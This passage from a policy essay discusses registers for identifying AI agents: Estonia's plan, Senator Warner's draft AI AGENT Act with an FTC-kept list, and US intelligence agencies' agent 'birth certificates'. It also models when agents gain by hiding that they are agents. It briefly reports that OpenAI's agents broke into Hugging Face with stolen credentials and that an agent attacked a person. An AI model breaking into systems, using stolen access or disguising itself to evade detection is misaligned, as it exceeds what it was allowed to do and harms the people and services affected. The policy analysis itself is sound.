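A code that Mari's agent shows everywhere would let services combine their records about her. The extra loss of privacy may be small within Estonia, where banks, clinics and public services already use the same personal code for each resident. It would be larger for a purchase that Mari could otherwise make without giving her name. Her privacy also depends a lot on which authorities may search the register and whether she finds out when they do. Estonia already lets residents see when public bodies have looked up some of their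 data, and it could do the same for searches of the register.

### Senator Warner's register of trusted agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act* on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services, and identifying agents is a means to that end.

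The bill would let a consumer appoint a "custodial user agent", an AI agent from an outside company that must act in the consumer's interests. Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would need an interface that treats outside agents fairly and lets them do the same things as users (DLA Piper, 2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft covers social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services.

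The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, would keep the register. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes it as a list of companies that sell agents. People could use a listed company to establish that a human owns an agent. Paubox, a secure email company, adds that FTC-approved independent bodies would check each company's privacy and security. Each company would have to link every agent to the identity of its human operator and let users grant or withdraw each agent's permissions.

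If companies kept the records linking agents to users, the US government would hold less information about ordinary people than under Estonia's plan. An investigator would trace the agent to the company, and then the user through the company. But DLA Piper also says that the register would "track designations". If that means the FTC would record which consumer has appointed which agent, most of the privacy advantage would disappear.

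According to Paubox, the penalty for a company that breaks the rules is removal from the register. The FTC could not forbid platforms from dealing with that company, so the company would lose its guaranteed access but might keep its customers. Removal could still be very expensive for a company that depends on one large platform.

Warner formally introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he cited the incident when presenting the bill. The incident is a poor example for a register of consumer products, because no consumer had appointed OpenAI's agents. Tech Policy Press finds that even the consumer side is not ready, since agents do not yet have legal duties to their users and users can't easily see what their agents do. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the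 current session ends on 3 January 2027.

An honest flag would defeat the bill's purpose by making agents easy to block. Amazon wanted Perplexity's shopping agent to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. Warner's bill takes away platforms' right to refuse but gives them some assurance in return, because a registered company has passed a check and can identify the user if something goes wrong.

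The duty to admit agents would change their incentives more than the register would. In the earlier example, an agent gained 10 by passing as a person and lost 2 if caught, so on a site that refused declared agents, hiding paid unless the site caught at least 83% of them. Now suppose the site must serve declared agents as well as it serves people, but declaring reveals the user, who values privacy at 2. Declaring is worth 8, so hiding pays only while

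$$10 - 12d > 8,$$

or while the chance of detection, $d$, is below about 17%. If declaring revealed nothing about the user, hiding would never pay. Equal treatment therefore gives an honest company most of its reason to come forward, and each extra demand for identity takes some of that reason away. Platforms would probably fight a duty to admit agents that nobody answers for, though, so the register may be the political price of equal treatment.

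### Birth certificates for government agents

The US government also wants to identify the agents on its own networks. Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, said in August that the government lacked a common identity system for agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) describes what he wants as a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents. His office planned to start testing tools that autumn.

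Cossa is concerned about what agents can access. Under "zero trust", a common approach to security, a network's operators trust no user or device automatically and give each as little access as possible. Agents make this difficult because people give them everything they need to work independently. To decide which files to open to an agent, an agency has to know which agent it is and what it may do, not only that it is an agent.

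An internal register avoids most of the problems of a public one. The agencies own the networks, so they can block any software that isn't on the register, and their employees already expect their work to be logged. An intruder could still steal a registered agent's credentials or hijack the agent, and the agent's birth certificate would not identify the intruder.

### Who would register

A public register attracts deployers who expect to behave well and don't mind being found. Fraudsters have every reason to stay off it, so it will rarely contain the agents that police most want to find. It will still help when an agent makes an honest mistake, such as ordering 300 chairs instead of three.

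Suppose 1% of agents are malicious and none of those register. If a share $h$ of honest agents register, the share of unregistered agents that are malicious is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99(1-h)}.$$

If half of the honest agents register, only about 2% of the unregistered agents are malicious, so a shop learns almost nothing from a missing registration. The malicious share reaches 50% when 99% of honest agents register, and 90% when about 99.9% do. A voluntary register will not come close to those registration rates, and Estonia's register can't reach them while it excludes companies.

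Deployers will register in large numbers only if they lose something valuable by not doing so. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, as an encouraging precedent. It became normal without central enforcement because web browsers promoted it and website owners wanted visitors. But a browser can always detect whether a website uses HTTPS, while a shop that wants to penalise unregistered agents first has to find out which visitors are agents.

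Supporters answer that banks and payment networks can provide the incentive, since most commercial agents eventually have to pay for something. Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down agents that have no ID at the point of payment. *How to Count AIs* would go further and make registration a condition of holding property or borrowing money through an A-corp. Banks are well placed to enforce such rules because they already check their customers' identities, keep records and face penalties if they don't.

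A bank could let an unregistered agent spend at most $200 a day. A thief's agent that got into an account with $3,000 would then need 15 days to empty it, which would give the customer time to notice. But the thief could avoid the limit by making the agent look like the customer. The bank could prevent this by applying the limit to all payments that a person hasn't confirmed, perhaps with a card and a PIN. Registration would then be a convenience for customers who want their agents to spend more.

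The incentive also affects only agents that need to pay in their own names, such as shopping assistants. The agents at Hugging Face paid for nothing there and used stolen credentials, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only a place to publish. That agent's deployer had to pay for the models, or at least get access to them, so an AI vendor could in principle have required registration first. A deployer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer doesn't need access from a vendor.
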